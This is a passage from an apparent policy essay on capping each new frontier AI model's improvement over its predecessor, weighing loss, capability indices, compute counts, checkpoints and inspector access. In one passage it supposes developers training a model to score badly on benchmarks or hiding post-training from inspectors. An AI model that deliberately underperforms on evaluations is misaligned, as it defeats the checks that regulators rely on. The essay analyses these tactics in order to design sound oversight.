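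An inspector can remove most of that advantage by making the reference curve pass through the predecessor's actual loss. The developer could still make the curve look steeper by training the smallest reference models badly. If this raised the apparent exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, the inspector would measure a true fourfold step as 3.2-fold. To prevent both tricks, the regulator could require developers to deposit their code, data and settings when they finish a model, and later have the inspector rerun exactly that recipe.

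### A separate limit on compute

A regulator could also limit training compute directly, for example to twice the predecessor's. This limit would not require an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, the other factor in the generation step. It would also limit the gains from methods that work best in very large runs. But it would block some growth that a cap on effective compute permits. A laboratory with an efficiency multiplier of 1.2 could raise its training compute 3.3-fold under a fourfold cap, but only twofold under this extra limit.

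Developers could get around the limit by moving compute from the final training run to experiments, generating training data, or training a large internal model from which they distil the official one. The regulator would have to define and count each of these uses, and companies could dispute the definitions.

Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of a company's total compute that goes to research on making AI more capable. In their example of a company's disclosure, that share is 64%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on AI research need audited reports of compute use, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

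### Shorter steps and checkpoints

Smaller steps with a minimum interval between models would reduce forecasting errors, since less can change in a few months than in a year. They would also reveal an unexpected jump sooner. But the measurement error does not shrink with the step. With an error factor of 1.5, a fourfold cap on yearly models allows a measured increase of 2.7 times. A twofold cap on models six months apart allows 1.3 times per model, or 1.8 times over the year.

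Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. If a law required at least 90 days between models, developers could still take four steps a year, and a fourfold cap on each step would allow 256-fold growth. To hold yearly growth to fourfold, the regulator would have to cap each step at 1.4. Even with an error factor of only 1.2, a developer would have to show a measured step below 1.2, so the cap would be nearly useless.

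A developer could get around the interval by training several models at once and releasing them in turn. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a gap between the end of one training run and the start of the next, but developers would lose months of training time. Developers might also describe a much better model as an update to the old one, so the rule should define a new generation by its measured improvement.

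Checkpoints could catch a developer's mistakes about its own next model. An inspector could measure the loss a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, and stop the run if the model was about to exceed the cap. These checks would cost little if the run went to plan, but stopping early could waste much of the money spent on a model designed for a longer run.

Checkpoint readings can understate how good the finished model will be, because loss drops further when the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of training. A developer could exaggerate this effect by keeping the learning rate high and saving its best data until after the last checkpoint. The inspector could have the developer copy the model at each checkpoint and finish training the copy in a short run, with a falling learning rate and the data planned for the final phase. That would show roughly how good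 the model would be if training ended there, but not how much post-training could improve it.

### Letting the strictest measure decide

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different index scores, so a regulator that used only one measure could miss a large improvement. It could instead calculate the step in three ways and apply the cap to the largest result. The first would use loss, and the second a capability index. The third would be effective compute, calculated by multiplying a count of all training operations, including reinforcement learning, by an efficiency multiplier from experiments or the default. The index would reflect post-training gains that loss misses. Loss would show improvements in the base model that had not yet led to higher benchmark scores. The operation count would show a large amount of reinforcement learning even if the benchmarks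 did not reflect its benefit.

Requiring a step to pass three measures instead of one would produce more false alarms. Suppose each measure is accurate to within a factor of 2, the cap is fourfold, and the regulator uses no guard band. A single measure would wrongly block a threefold step 21% of the time, while three measures with independent errors would block it about half the time. But the chance that a sixfold step passed would fall from 13% to 0.2%. Real measures would share some of their errors, so both effects would be smaller.

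The noisiest measure, usually the capability index, would determine the outcome in most cases. A guard band wide enough to cover the index's errors would leave almost no room under a fourfold cap. A regulator could instead treat a high index score as a reason to inspect a model more closely, but not as sufficient grounds to block it.

A developer could still manipulate all three measures, though this is harder than manipulating one. It could train its model to do badly on the benchmarks, or delay part of the post-training until after the inspection. A developer under a cap has no reason to inflate its index score, so a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. Repeating the tests after release would discourage developers from delaying post-training.

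### Why existing laws count operations

Current laws avoid most of these difficulties by setting thresholds in physical compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25. According to *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, from the legal news service Mondaq, the EU presumes that models above its threshold carry systemic risk, and their providers have two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office.

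The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept some error in these estimates. Mondaq and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* both report a margin of 30%. Providers must keep records of their method. They may estimate the operations from the model's architecture or track the use of their chips. The chip method comes down to this formula:

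training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

An inspector can estimate the computation used to train a model in two ways and check one against the other, because the two methods use different records. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run for 90 days at 40% of that speed perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the developer trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives almost the same total.

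The efficiency multiplier depends on how an old recipe would have performed in a training run that never took place, so the inspector has to rely on a fitted curve to estimate it. The other numbers in these calculations describe things that happened, and developers keep logs or invoices for most of them.

Errors also matter less under a threshold than under a per-generation cap. Most models are far above or below 10^25 operations, so a 30% error rarely changes which rules apply to them. If an error does misclassify a model, its developer gains or escapes some duties, but the threshold does not ban the model. Under a cap, developers would plan each model to finish close to the limit, and a small error could decide whether they may release it.

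The European margin would be too loose for such a cap. If a developer overstated one model's compute by the full margin and understated its successor's by the same margin, the true growth in physical compute could be nearly 1.9 times the reported growth (1.3 / 0.7). Requiring developers to count compute the same way for both models would cancel much of this error.

The Commission's guidelines already contain a threshold that compares a model with an earlier one. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that a company that modifies another company's model may become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it can use fixed thresholds, which serve the same purpose as a default multiplier.

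Physical compute is easy to check but doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 10^25 about 27 months later.

### The data a regulator needs

To estimate the efficiency multiplier, a regulator needs paired training runs, in which the developer trains small models with the predecessor's recipe and the new one, at the same sizes and with the same compute. The inspector should choose the sizes and random seeds so that the developer cannot pick favourable runs. Runs at 1, 3 and 10% of the predecessor's compute would use 14% of that amount for each recipe, or 28% for both. These runs would give the slope of the predecessor's loss curve and show whether the new recipe's advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

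Developers would also have to keep old models, so that the inspector could test each new model and its predecessor on the same text, which should be secret and newer than either model's training data. Ivanov used nine datasets, all newer than the training data of every model in the study, and combining them into three different mixes barely changed the main result. Ivanov did not publish the text, for copyright reasons, so anyone who wants to repeat the test has to collect it again or ask for it. A regulator could keep its own collection secret permanently. Recent text may favour the newer model, whose training data are closer in date, and the inspector would then overstate the step. Including some unpublished text on subjects that change slowly would help detect this bias.

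A per-generation cap compares models within one family, so a regulator does not need scores that are comparable between companies. Mowshowitz calls on every frontier laboratory to publish its perplexity but would accept figures that cannot be compared across companies at first, because progress within one model family matters most.

Inspectors would have to work inside the companies to check the code, data and paired runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures are useful for other limits, but a regulator enforcing a cap on effective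 compute would also need the results of paired runs.

No law yet guarantees this kind of access. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the US president and six companies agreed in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary. Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks discussing perplexity could help companies develop the shared standards they promised in the accord.

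Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can lose the right to publish their findings, as METR did with much of its evidence on Anthropic. A regulator would need a legal right to see the records and reach its own decision, even if it published only whether a model had passed. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they note that OpenAI did not specify who that would be in its proposal.

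### Post-training and secrecy

A strict margin gives developers a strong reason to look for progress that the regulator measures badly. Lorica and Kaplan warn that developers with little room to improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning. If Ivanov's results hold at the leading laboratories, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov replies that halving the speed is better than doing nothing and might be the right amount. Larsen and colleagues consider a loss limit incomplete but still useful, since governments or companies could later add limits on post-training. They admit it could crowd out better measures, but think the benefit of creating a real standard probably outweighs that risk. These arguments justify starting with a limit on loss, but not making it very strict. A wide guard band on loss, with no limit on post-training, would heavily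 burden developers and shift their effort to post-training, the part of training the regulator understands least.

Developers might also become more secretive. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses even though they help competitors judge its progress. Companies would be less willing to publish such figures if they could later count against them. They might use a powerful model internally and never submit it for approval. A regulator could respond by requiring confidential reports on every large model a company trains, whether or not the company releases it. The regulator would then have the data it needs, but outside researchers could lose much of the public evidence they use to check its estimates.

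Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a limit on loss would keep discovering algorithms they could not use, and that these could leak or be stolen. But they say almost every way of slowing AI has a similar problem. For instance, a company that moved its chips away from research could move them back. In their view, accumulating unused algorithms does more harm than good only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They would still prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

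In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect domestic limits to slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. A per-generation cap would hold back the models available for distillation. It would leave worse algorithms to steal only if it also slowed research, because companies could still steal new algorithms that the cap kept out of the next model.
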